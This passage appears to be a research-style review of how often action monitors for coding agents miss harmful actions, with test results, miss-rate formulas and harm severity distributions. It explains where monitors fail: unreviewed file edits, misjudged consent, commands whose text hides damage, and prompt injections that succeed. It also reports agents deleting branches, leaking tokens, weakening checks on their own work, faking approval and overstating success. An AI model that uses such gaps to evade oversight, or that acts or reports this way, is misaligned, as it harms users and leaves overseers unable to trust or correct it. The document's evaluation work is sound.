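# How good a monitor of coding-agent actions must be when harms range from trivial to catastrophic

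## What does an action monitor do, and what counts as a miss?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work on its own. Given a request in ordinary language, it runs shell commands, edits files, calls online services and reads the results until it finishes or needs help. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Qwen Code from Alibaba are widely used examples. Most of what these agents do is harmless, and when they do cause harm, it is often because they try to help and go too far. The incidents listed in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* include an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal compute cluster, and one that attempted migrations against a production database.

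An action monitor is a system that judges an agent's proposed action and can block it before it runs. Vendors and researchers also call it a classifier, a reviewer or a permission checker. There are two alternatives to using a monitor for risky actions. One is to have a human decide. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The other is to let actions run without review. Claude Code users can switch the questions off, and Codex has a comparable setting, full access, which OpenAI says removes the limits on both files and network access.

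Monitors have spread mainly because people tire of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. A developer who faces hundreds of prompts a day is unlikely to read each one closely, though the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are safe. Anthropic began making its monitor, auto mode, the default in August 2026, while still advising users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

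### One command through Claude Code's auto mode

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches", an example Anthropic adapted from its own incident log. Branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository. Some exist only on the user's machine, others on a server the whole team shares. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks out those whose names match a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them.

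Claude Code first compares the command with any rules that the user or an administrator has written. A deny rule stops it, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets it run. When auto mode starts, Claude Code sets aside allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as a rule approving everything that starts with `python`. If no rule matches, Claude Code checks whether the action needs review. Read-only actions and most file edits inside the working directory don't, so a command that lists branches runs at once. The deletion does need review, so it goes to the classifier, a separate language model.

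The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls (apart from read-only lookups) and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds tool outputs, because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. The classifier therefore has to judge the deletion without the output of the listing command, which might have shown who owned each branch.

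In the fast stage, the model answers only "block" or "allow" and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "allow", the command runs. If it answers "block", the reasoning stage checks the same input against the block rules, the exceptions and the user's authorisation, then decides. Anthropic thinks the deletion in the example should not run, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. A more specific request could have changed the outcome. For instance, "force-push this branch" authorises overwriting a branch's history by force, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. User requests can't override a few hard rules, such as the built-in one against sending data outside.

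The agent gets the denial as the result of its command, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not try to bypass the block. It might then delete only local branches, or ask the user which ones to remove. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. An unattended run has no user to prompt. Claude Code originally ended such a run at that point, but it now leaves the blocked action undone and lets the agent continue.

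The reasoning stage is there to remove false alarms, but it can only add misses, because a harmful command runs if either stage clears it. In Anthropic's launch tests, adding it to the fast stage raised the share of harmful actions let through from 6.6% to 17% and cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. These figures imply that the reasoning stage released about 11% of the harmful actions that reached it and about 95% of the harmless ones. Most buyers would probably accept that trade-off, but the fast stage's miss rate is not a good estimate of the product's.

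### Two other designs

OpenAI uses a different rule for which actions get reviewed. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review. To do anything else, such as write to another directory or contact a website, the agent has to request permission. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a second Codex agent answers these requests in the user's place. This reviewer has more information than Claude Code's classifier because its transcript includes tool outputs and it can run read-only checks. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

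*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

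Watcher Live, a product of the AI safety company Apollo Research, works with both Claude Code and Codex. Fixed rules settle 55% of actions in Apollo's own traffic. A cheap model screens the rest and escalates about 6% of all actions to a stronger model for the final decision. The design described in Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* stands out because the model scores each action from 1 (entirely benign) to 10 (catastrophic for the organisation). The customer chooses the score at which blocking starts, which is 6 by default.

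A threshold complicates what counts as a miss. Apollo gives a score of 4 to an agent that deletes untracked files outside the scope of its task. The default setting allows that deletion, so the monitor has worked as its makers intended, but the user has still lost the files. The deletion counts as a miss when measuring how much harm gets past the monitor, but not when testing the product against its specification.

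### The rates and what they leave out

A harmful proposal is an action the agent proposes that would cause harm the user did not authorise. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful proposals that run anyway. The catch rate, or recall, is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks. The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful.

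In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 operations requests. Many were deliberately vague, such as a request to cancel "my stale job" for a ticket. They then compared each of the agent's 253 state-changing actions with a list of what the user was entitled to change.

| | Blocked | Allowed to run | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 27 | 115 | 142 |
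| Harmless | 22 | 89 | 111 |
| Total | 49 | 204 | 253 |

The miss rate is 115 out of 142, or 81.0%, so the catch rate is 19.0%. The false-alarm rate is 22 out of 111, or 19.8%. The base rate is 142 out of 253, or 56%, far higher than in ordinary work, because the benchmark sets permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Ji and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and warn against reading its miss rate as a figure for normal use.

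Neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. In this table they are almost equal, so blocking one action in five at random would have scored about as well. A monitor that blocks everything would have a miss rate of zero. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial case of this. Putting a stronger model into Claude Code's checker reduced misses from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. The improvement came entirely from the model refusing all 197 requests for second-stage reasoning, because Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

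A miss rate can't be inferred from the number of blocks in daily traffic either. OpenAI's seven denials in 10,000 actions are consistent with the other 9,993 containing no harmful actions or fifty. Finding out requires someone to label the actions that ran, which is laborious when few are harmful. This explains why Anthropic could measure false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls but misses on only 52 real harmful actions.

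Labels can depend on rules that the user never stated. Ji and colleagues derived their labels from the scope of each request, a process they describe as mechanical. Yang and colleagues ran three agents on the same benchmark and found that 132 of the 143 actions labelled out of scope broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs. In one case, the user asked the agent to remove stale files from a range of tickets, the agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the monitor allowed the deletion. The reference answer permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request did not include that limit. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the monitors blocked most of the same actions.

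So a good part of the 81% probably reflects information the monitor was never given. That matters for building a better classifier, but much less to the person whose files are gone. That person's view seems the right one for deciding how many misses an organisation can tolerate, so any unauthorised harmful action that runs counts as a miss, even if the monitor lacked the information to catch it.

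### Per action, end to end, per session

The 81% covers every harmful action the agent took, whether or not the classifier received it. Of the 253 actions, 93 were file edits inside the project directory, which auto mode allows without review, and 51 of those were harmful. In most of these cases, the agent looked for the usual command-line tool, didn't find it, and instead edited the file that recorded the state of the system. The classifier was never called on these edits, so they weren't classifier errors.

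Harmful actions that run without ever reaching the monitor make up its coverage gap. If *g* is the share of harmful actions in the gap and *m* is the miss rate among those the monitor does judge, then

end-to-end miss rate = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *m*.

Here *g* is 51/142, or 36%. The classifier judged the other 91 harmful actions and passed 64 of them, so *m* is 70.3%. The formula reproduces the 81.0% end-to-end miss rate. Even a perfect classifier, with *m* at zero, would have left an end-to-end miss rate of 36%. Someone working only from the classifier's log would find the 70.3% but would not see the other 51 harmful actions.

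Every design leaves some actions unreviewed. Anthropic says it exempts edits to project files because developers can review them through version control, which is sensible for source code but much less so for a file that controls running jobs. Claude Code does now send edits of certain protected paths, such as the repository's own records, to the classifier. Anthropic also warns that a narrow allow rule can let a destructive argument through unreviewed, and it offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier. In OpenAI's snapshot of Auto-review, 93% of actions went unreviewed. The sandbox limits what those actions can damage, so this is less serious than it sounds. Files inside the sandbox remain exposed, though, and Trębacz and colleagues say that a model hiding its intentions could act there without involving the reviewer.

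A monitor can also receive a command whose text doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command to delete old build files and compile again. Depending on a file in the project, it may delete only files that the next build will recreate, or it may delete the source code and the repository's history. If the monitor approves the command in the second case, that is an ordinary miss rather than a coverage gap, because the monitor did evaluate the command, but a better evaluation of the same text wouldn't have prevented it.

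Counting by session changes the figures again. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Codex's monitor approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions (93%), while 54 of 128 tasks (42%) ended with an out-of-scope change. The task figure includes tasks in which the agent proposed nothing wrong, and it counts a task once however many bad actions ran in it. It therefore depends on both the agent and the monitor, and a more careful agent would lower it even if the monitor stayed the same.

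Even for sessions that contain harmful proposals, there are two ways to count misses, and they can give very different results. Suppose a monitor misses 17% of harmful actions, and an agent makes three harmful attempts in a session, which is as many as auto mode's limit on consecutive blocks allows. Assume the three verdicts are independent. If any one attempt would do all the damage, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. If instead the session counts as caught when the monitor rejects any of the three, the chance of a miss is 0.17³, about 0.5%. Both percentages are rough, because real verdicts on similar attempts are unlikely to be independent. One of OpenAI's published tests of Auto-review uses the more generous count, checking whether the reviewer would reject any action in the sequence. That is reasonable for harms that need several steps, or where a single rejection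 brings in a human, but it is misleading for a deletion that takes one command.

For an organisation that has to live with the consequences, the most useful starting point is the end-to-end rate per harmful proposal, because it can be multiplied by the number of proposals to give a number of harms. Even then it leaves out their size. Sort the harmful proposals into severity bands, classes of harms of similar size, and the expected yearly loss is

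*L* = Σ *nᵢ* × *mᵢ* × *cᵢ*,

where *nᵢ* is the number of harmful proposals a year in band *i*, *mᵢ* the end-to-end miss rate in that band, and *cᵢ* the average cost of one such harm. A monitor that misses half of all harmful proposals may be perfectly adequate if there are few of them and each takes ten minutes to repair. A monitor that misses one in a thousand may be unacceptable if the one it misses could close the company. How many misses are acceptable thus depends on how often harmful proposals of each size arrive and what each would cost, and neither quantity appears anywhere in the monitor's miss rate.

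## What miss rates have been measured?

Published miss rates for action monitors range from about 1% to 93%. A single product can span much of that range. Claude Code's auto mode missed 6% of harmful actions in one test and 81% in another. The tests differ in where the harmful actions came from and in what the testers counted as harm. Few testers sorted their cases by severity, so most results give one miss rate for an unknown mix of minor and severe harms.

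### Real harmful actions

Anthropic measured its 17% miss rate on 52 harmful actions from its own employees' sessions. In each case, the employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The monitor missed nine of the 52, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic's 6.6% miss rate for the fast stage can't be a single count out of 52, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic probably averaged several runs of the test, which reduces the effect of the classifier's randomness, but the sample still contains only 52 situations.

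The way Anthropic found these cases could bias the rate in either direction. The sample omits harmful actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier may well miss the same ones. But employees may also have refused some actions that would have done little damage. Anthropic doesn't report how severe the 52 cases were.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. The user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), which doesn't mention force-pushing, or had approved something similar earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It also tried showing the classifier only the agent's tool calls, without the user's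 messages. That version had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

The 0.4% false-alarm rate, or about 40 blocks in 10,000 calls, comes from ordinary traffic, where most calls are routine and easy to approve. The misses come from a different and much harder set of actions.

### Planted commands and synthetic attacks

Real harmful actions are scarce, so most testers write their own. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send data outside the organisation, for example by pushing code to an untrusted server or putting credentials in a web address, and disguised many of them. Auto mode missed 5.7%. The larger sample narrows the interval to between 4.4% and 7.3%, but it covers only one kind of harm. Consent is rarely in doubt for that kind, since hardly any request amounts to permission to send passwords to a stranger's server. Auto mode therefore has less chance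 to wrongly conclude that the user consented, which is the mistake behind most of the real misses.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and missed 116 (11%). The testers stopped six of those 116. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

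This is good evidence that auto mode beats habitual clicking, but weaker evidence about developers guarding their own production systems, because the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how severe the commands were or how many different ones there were, which limits what the test shows about auto mode itself. If the vendor used a few commands many times, the 1,053 verdicts are much weaker evidence than 1,053 separate cases would be.

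Anthropic also had Apollo Research attack auto mode in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and auto mode at first missed 12% of them. The miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. On a set of attacks kept hidden from Anthropic, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Starting from 12%, that gives a miss rate of just under 8% (6% plus 1.8%), so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. An attack designed to slip past the classifier may be harder to catch than an honest mistake, but it may also be easier, since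 no request from the user seems to excuse it.

Trębacz and colleagues report three catch rates for Codex's Auto-review, from existing and synthetic test sets. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions, which include unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections, in which hostile text in a file or web page hijacks the agent. It caught 96.1% on MonitoringBench Hard, using the more generous count, which requires only one rejection per sequence. Auto-review also blocked 0.9% of the escalated actions that OpenAI's staff had approved by hand, which is roughly its false-alarm rate on the actions it reviews. Trębacz and colleagues don't give sample sizes for the safety tests, so we can't calculate confidence intervals for the three catch rates.

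Published results for other monitors have similar gaps. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, is about monitors that review an agent's transcript after the actions have run. Anthropic publishes how often such monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often a flagged transcript passes the later filters and reaches a human.

An outside test of prompt injections was less favourable to Auto-review than OpenAI's own test. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against Codex in full access mode and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review on. If the two runs were otherwise alike, Auto-review and its sandbox let through about 31% of the attacks that would have worked without them, whereas OpenAI's test implies 0.7%. The outside result may deserve less weight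 because a competitor paid for the test, Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser tools, and OpenAI has since released a new version. However, in *From Research to Product*, Apollo Research reports that it red-teamed Auto-review in September 2026 and found vulnerabilities that OpenAI is working to fix.

In the same test, none of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. With permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, less than one attack in 720. The monitor therefore had almost nothing to catch, so the result is very weak evidence about auto mode.

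The lowest published miss rates come from a different kind of monitor. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 22 decision models, which answer a list of yes-or-no questions with probabilities instead of text. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells such a monitor. Each model checked synthetic tool calls against rules such as "permanently deletes data". With a one-sentence definition of each rule, a model called Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of the hazards and would have interrupted 30.6% of 252 harmless actions. When Beno added examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover, detection rose to 98.2% and interruptions fell to 4.8%. With those examples, the seven leading models missed between 0.5% and 1.3% of hazardous actions, meaning that no rule fired. On scenarios written later, Jev's detection rate was lower, at 95.6%.

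These monitors have an easier job than auto mode. Beno checks whether an action has a hazardous property, not whether the user authorised it, so deleting a database counts as a hazard even if the user asked for it. Beno's scoring also excluded any label that the evidence in the call couldn't settle. These choices are sensible for a product that refers hazards to the user, but they remove the question that auto mode most often gets wrong.

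### Requests with unstated limits

The stress test by Ji and colleagues is almost entirely about that question. Its end-to-end miss rate was 81.0% (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), and chance can't explain the difference from Anthropic's 17%. The coverage gap explains only part of that difference. Even among the actions that reached the classifier, auto mode blocked 32% of the harmless ones and 30% of the harmful ones.

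Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks in November 2026 on newer versions of three products and got similar results.

| Monitor | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |

For all three, the difference between the shares of harmful and harmless actions blocked could be due to chance. The Claude Code figure is also very uncertain. Its interval runs from 35% to 72%, and when Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions, they got 10 misses in one run and 16 in another. The classifier's randomness alone can easily shift the result of a single run on a small benchmark by ten percentage points.

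Better models and more information helped surprisingly little. Yang and colleagues tested nine models, in ten settings, with the same checking procedure and found miss rates from 29% to 87%. The setting that best separated harmful from harmless actions still missed 29% of the harmful ones and blocked 30% of the harmless ones. The average miss rate stayed about the same when the models were also given the outputs of earlier commands, at 62% compared with 58% without them.

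Miss rates on the same actions fell when the request included a sentence specifying whose objects the agent could touch, in which environment and for which component. Claude Code's rate fell from 67% to 8%, Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%, and Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26%. False alarms also fell, to 3% or less. With the sentence added, command outputs became useful too, cutting the average miss rate in the common procedure from 9% to 2%. For example, a command to cancel a job contains only the job number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier listing. A monitor can use that listing to judge whether the cancellation is allowed, but only if the request specifies whose jobs the agent may cancel.

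These figures are close to best-case because Yang and colleagues took each sentence from the benchmark's answer key. An ordinary user or administrator would forget some limits and get others wrong.

Stating the limits also changes the agent's behaviour. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the added sentences, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) removed a statement of what the user had consented to, and the rate at which Claude Code overstepped on paired scenarios rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Clear limits reduce both the number of harmful proposals and the share that the monitor misses. Benchmarks that state the limits are also hard to compare with those that don't, because they may mostly measure whether an agent or a monitor can follow a written rule.

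### Harm that the command text hides

Even when the user's request is clear, a monitor can't judge a command without knowing what it will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of a build command that might or might not delete the source code. To find out what a command does, their monitor, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and records what happens. Caper then summarizes the files changed, credentials read and connections attempted, and a language model compares this summary with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

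Wu and colleagues tested Caper and six existing systems on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a legitimate request leads to harm if the agent carries it out naively. YoloFS-Ext, which they created, has 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each dangerous task is paired with a safe one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

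| | Tasks ending in harm, SABER | Tasks ending in harm, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No monitor | 19.7% | 71.6% | none |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

These figures are shares of tasks, not miss rates, but dividing them by the rate without a monitor shows roughly how much harm got through. On SABER, about three quarters of the harm remained under auto mode and about a third under Caper. The auto mode figure is less reliable because auto mode ran inside Claude Code and the unmonitored agent didn't.

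A monitor that reads only text can reduce hidden harm if it is suspicious enough, but it then blocks many safe tasks too. Without the report of effects, the language model in Caper cut harm on YoloFS-Ext to 17.6% of tasks but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it cut harm further and blocked almost none of the safe twins.

The result on YoloFS-Ext probably makes Caper look better than it is. Caper's inventors designed the benchmark, and its harms are always changes to files, which Caper records directly. Caper's advantage is smaller but still large on SABER, which other researchers built. Caper can't take back anything that leaves the container. It works only where the first run can happen without a network connection, or with one that gives fake answers. Wu and colleagues did not test it against attackers who know how it works.

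### Why the results for auto mode range from 6% to 81%

Auto mode appears in enough tests to show how much the choice of cases matters.

| Test | Harmful actions | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% | not given |
| Anthropic, Apollo's attacks after hardening | not given | 7% | not given |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | 24 | 8% | 2% |
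| Anthropic, commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% | not given |
| Anthropic, real actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits unstated | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70% | 32% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81% | 20% |

The cases in the stress tests must have been harder to tell apart than Anthropic's own, because auto mode had many more misses and many more false alarms on them. A change in strictness would have moved the two rates in opposite directions, since a stricter monitor misses less and raises more false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found this trade-off consistently among 22 language models that judged question answering, code generation and reasoning.

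Changes to the product explain little of the spread in miss rates. Auto mode's classifier used Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and Claude Sonnet 5 when Yang and colleagues tested it, but its miss rate on requests with unstated limits stayed above 50%. The coverage gap accounts for the difference between 70% and 81%. Most of the remaining spread seems to depend on whether the request and the command text together contained enough information to decide the case.

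The miss rate an organisation should use therefore depends on how its harmful proposals arise. For ordinary development work, 17% is the most sensible starting point because it comes from real actions, though the interval around it is wide. For vague clean-up requests on systems that several teams share, a miss rate of half or more is realistic unless someone has written down the limits. The rates of 5% to 11% apply to actions that would be wrong under almost any request.

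### Do monitors miss serious harms less often?

To estimate its losses, an organisation needs a miss rate for each severity band, but there is little published evidence on these rates. Most of it suggests that monitors mainly miss the less severe harms.

Measured miss rates depend partly on which harms are counted. The 99.3% catch rate that Trębacz and colleagues report for prompt injections covers three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When they include every category in the test, such as destructive deletions and tampering with data, the catch rate drops to 90.2%, and the miss rate rises fourteenfold, from 0.7% to 9.8%. The increase comes largely from counting small harms. They explain that Auto-review allowed most of the missed actions because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that their researchers often agreed. That explanation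 fits OpenAI's description of Auto-review's policy, which focuses on leaked secrets, broad weakening of security and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage.

The choice of definition can also hide harm. Most benchmarks record only whether the attacker achieved their goal, while *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst thing the agent did in each run. On a standard set of prompt injections, one defence had an attack success rate of zero but still let the agent leak data across a boundary.

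Codex's reviewer gives more direct evidence, because it rates each action for both risk and authorisation. In one of the runs where Yang and colleagues had stated the limits, the reviewer gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible. So the reviewer is stricter where it expects more damage. However, it assigns the risk ratings itself, and a disastrous action that it mistakenly rated medium-risk would have had about an even chance of being approved.

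Apollo Research is unusual in publishing results by severity. Its test set for Watcher Live has 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions, with failures of a chosen severity inserted into records of real work. A researcher labelled more than 100 of the attack steps by hand, and Apollo used language models to label the rest, checking their labels against the researcher's. With default settings, Watcher blocked 92.9% of the calls at severity 8 to 10, including every call at 9 and 10, and none of the calls at severity 1 to 3. A cheaper version blocked 88.4% of the calls at severity 8 to 10 and under 1% of the harmless calls.

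The misses by the default version must therefore all be at severity 8, which includes creating an unmonitored subagent with broad permissions and moving internal data outside its trusted environment. Apollo doesn't say how many calls it tested at each level. If the three levels were equally common, the miss rate at severity 8 would be about 21%. The perfect score at 9 and 10 is encouraging, but it is hard to know how reliable it is without the number of cases. Apollo also chose Watcher's models and blocking thresholds based on their results on its own evaluations, so the product may do worse on cases it wasn't tuned for.

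OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a long-running model had misbehaved, and judged everything the monitor missed to be of low severity. The paper gives neither a miss rate nor the number of cases. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, but it timed out before it did anything. OpenAI seems to have graded this miss by what happened, and someone who considered what could have happened might well have rated it more severe.

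All of this evidence concerns harms whose severity someone could recognise from the information available. There are two reasons to doubt that the pattern holds more widely. First, in most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but allowed the action because it judged that the user had agreed to it. More obvious danger wouldn't necessarily have changed that judgement. Second, the text of a command may not show the damage it will do. In one task that Wu and colleagues describe, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, the agent proposed that command, and auto mode allowed it. The command also dropped three tables. Auto mode would have received the same text whether the tables held test data or the company's only customer records, so there is no reason to expect its miss rate for harms of this kind to fall as the damage grows.

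## How are the harms spread from trivial to catastrophic?

Most of the harm that coding agents do is small and easy to undo. In a study of 20,574 real sessions, about nine in ten of the episodes where an agent went wrong only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and 11 out of 16,118 did damage that was hard to reverse. The worst harms are much harder to count because they are rare and mostly happen in private, and it is even harder to put a value on them.

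### How testers score severity

Watcher Live scores the severity of an action from 1 to 10. Apollo Research defines severity as the loss of control that the action causes or reveals. An action can score high because it takes data or systems out of the user's control, or because it suggests that the agent has stopped following the user's intent. The score depends on whether the user authorised the action, how many people it affects, how hard it would be to recover from, and whether it would move data across a boundary, such as from confidential to public.

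| Score | Apollo's guidance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Never block | Commenting out an unreliable test in a local run |
| 4–6 | Block under strict settings | Reading a credentials file that the task doesn't need (5) |
| 7–8 | Block even under permissive settings | Force-pushing over the repository's default branch (7) |
| 9–10 | Always block | Destroying production data beyond recovery (9), or exposing secrets on a mass scale (10) |

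The score covers both what an action does and what it is likely to lead to. Reading a credentials file scores 5 if nothing suspicious came before it. If the agent seems to be following an attacker's instructions, the same read is much more serious, because the agent would probably send the credentials out next. Apollo also notes that the immediate damage at level 8 may be modest. The number of level 8 actions therefore partly reflects how many agents are untrustworthy, and would be a poor guide to the number of large losses.

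Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10 that is closer to measuring damage alone. A fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and company-wide, irreversible harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code, scores 10. Anthropic separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, whereas Apollo includes authorisation in its score. The two scales can also score the same harm differently, as lost production data is Anthropic's example of a 7, but Apollo gives it a 9 if nobody can restore it.

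OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses a shorter scale, from 0 to 4. Level 3 is misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval or disabling monitoring systems. Level 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has never seen GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, reach level 4, and only synthetic tests have ever triggered it. That is reassuring about the model's aims, but it doesn't show how much harm the model could do by accident. Level 3 would cover both an agent that wiped out a company's only customer database by mistake and one that uploaded a single sensitive image to an unapproved service.

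### How often serious harms occur

The closest thing to a published severity distribution is in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study used logs that developers had made public from 1,639 code repositories. GPT-5.4 extracted episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and graded the consequences of each.

| Consequence | Share of 16,118 episodes |
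|---|---:|
| No damage | 0.08% |
| Effort or trust only | 90.50% |
| System damage, easily reversed | 8.44% |
| System damage, hard to reverse | 0.07% |
| Not observable from the log | 0.91% |

Most of the 90.50%, which includes misread requests and false claims that the work was finished, has little relevance to an action monitor. The episodes of system damage are more relevant, although many of them are faulty code that broke a build. Of the 1,372 system damage episodes, 1,361 were easy to reverse and 11 were not, a ratio of about 124 to 1.

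Eleven hard-to-reverse episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one per 1,900 sessions. If the episodes occurred independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 3,700 to one in 1,050. Grading errors add at least as much uncertainty. When Tang and colleagues checked 100 episodes by hand, GPT-5.4's severity grade was right 64% of the time, and the two human experts agreed on only 71%. A random sample of 100 would contain 0.07 hard-to-reverse episodes on average, so the check provides almost no evidence of how accurate the grades are for severe episodes. If 1% of the episodes graded "easily reversed" were actually hard to reverse, the count would rise from 11 to about 25.

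Damage to external state, meaning anything outside the project and its environment, was hard to reverse far more often than damage to code or the task at hand. The percentages that Tang and colleagues report imply five hard-to-reverse cases out of 49 (about 10%) for external state and one out of 1,040 for code or the task. Five cases are too few to give a precise rate, but a hundredfold difference is unlikely to be chance. The hard-to-reverse cases included an agent that finalised a release without confirmation and one that rewrote a repository's history and deleted uncommitted work. External damage also made up a larger share of system damage among agents that run in a terminal (7.8%) than among those built into a code editor (1.6%). An organisation that gives its agents access to deployment tools and outside services should therefore expect a larger share of its harms to be severe than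 in the overall figures.

The sample probably understates severe harm. Tang and colleagues could count only damage that a developer complained about in the chat, so they missed anything discovered later. The sample also includes only developers who were willing to publish their logs, and a company that has just lost its customer records is unlikely to do that. These developers were also present to intervene. Of the episodes with a visible resolution, 91% ended only after the developer pushed back, and Tang and colleagues doubt that this protection will last as agents do more work unattended.

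#### Severe misbehaviour per session

More than a quarter of the sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a dataset of real coding-agent sessions from open-source developers. Language models have also graded SWE-chat sessions for two kinds of misbehaviour. They found severe monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check on its own work without permission, in 1.9% of sessions, and severe overselling, in which the agent claims more success than it achieved, in 1.8%.

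The 1.9% is about 35 times the rate of hard-to-reverse damage in the study by Tang and colleagues, mostly because "severe" means something different here. A case counted as severe if the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going straight into production, or if the conduct was flagrant, such as faking a reviewer's approval, even when it had little effect. The graders could also count cases that no developer had noticed. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for an agent to break. For an organisation estimating its losses, 1.9% is better read as a warning about how often agents get around checks than as a rate of serious harm.

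#### Anthropic's flagged sessions

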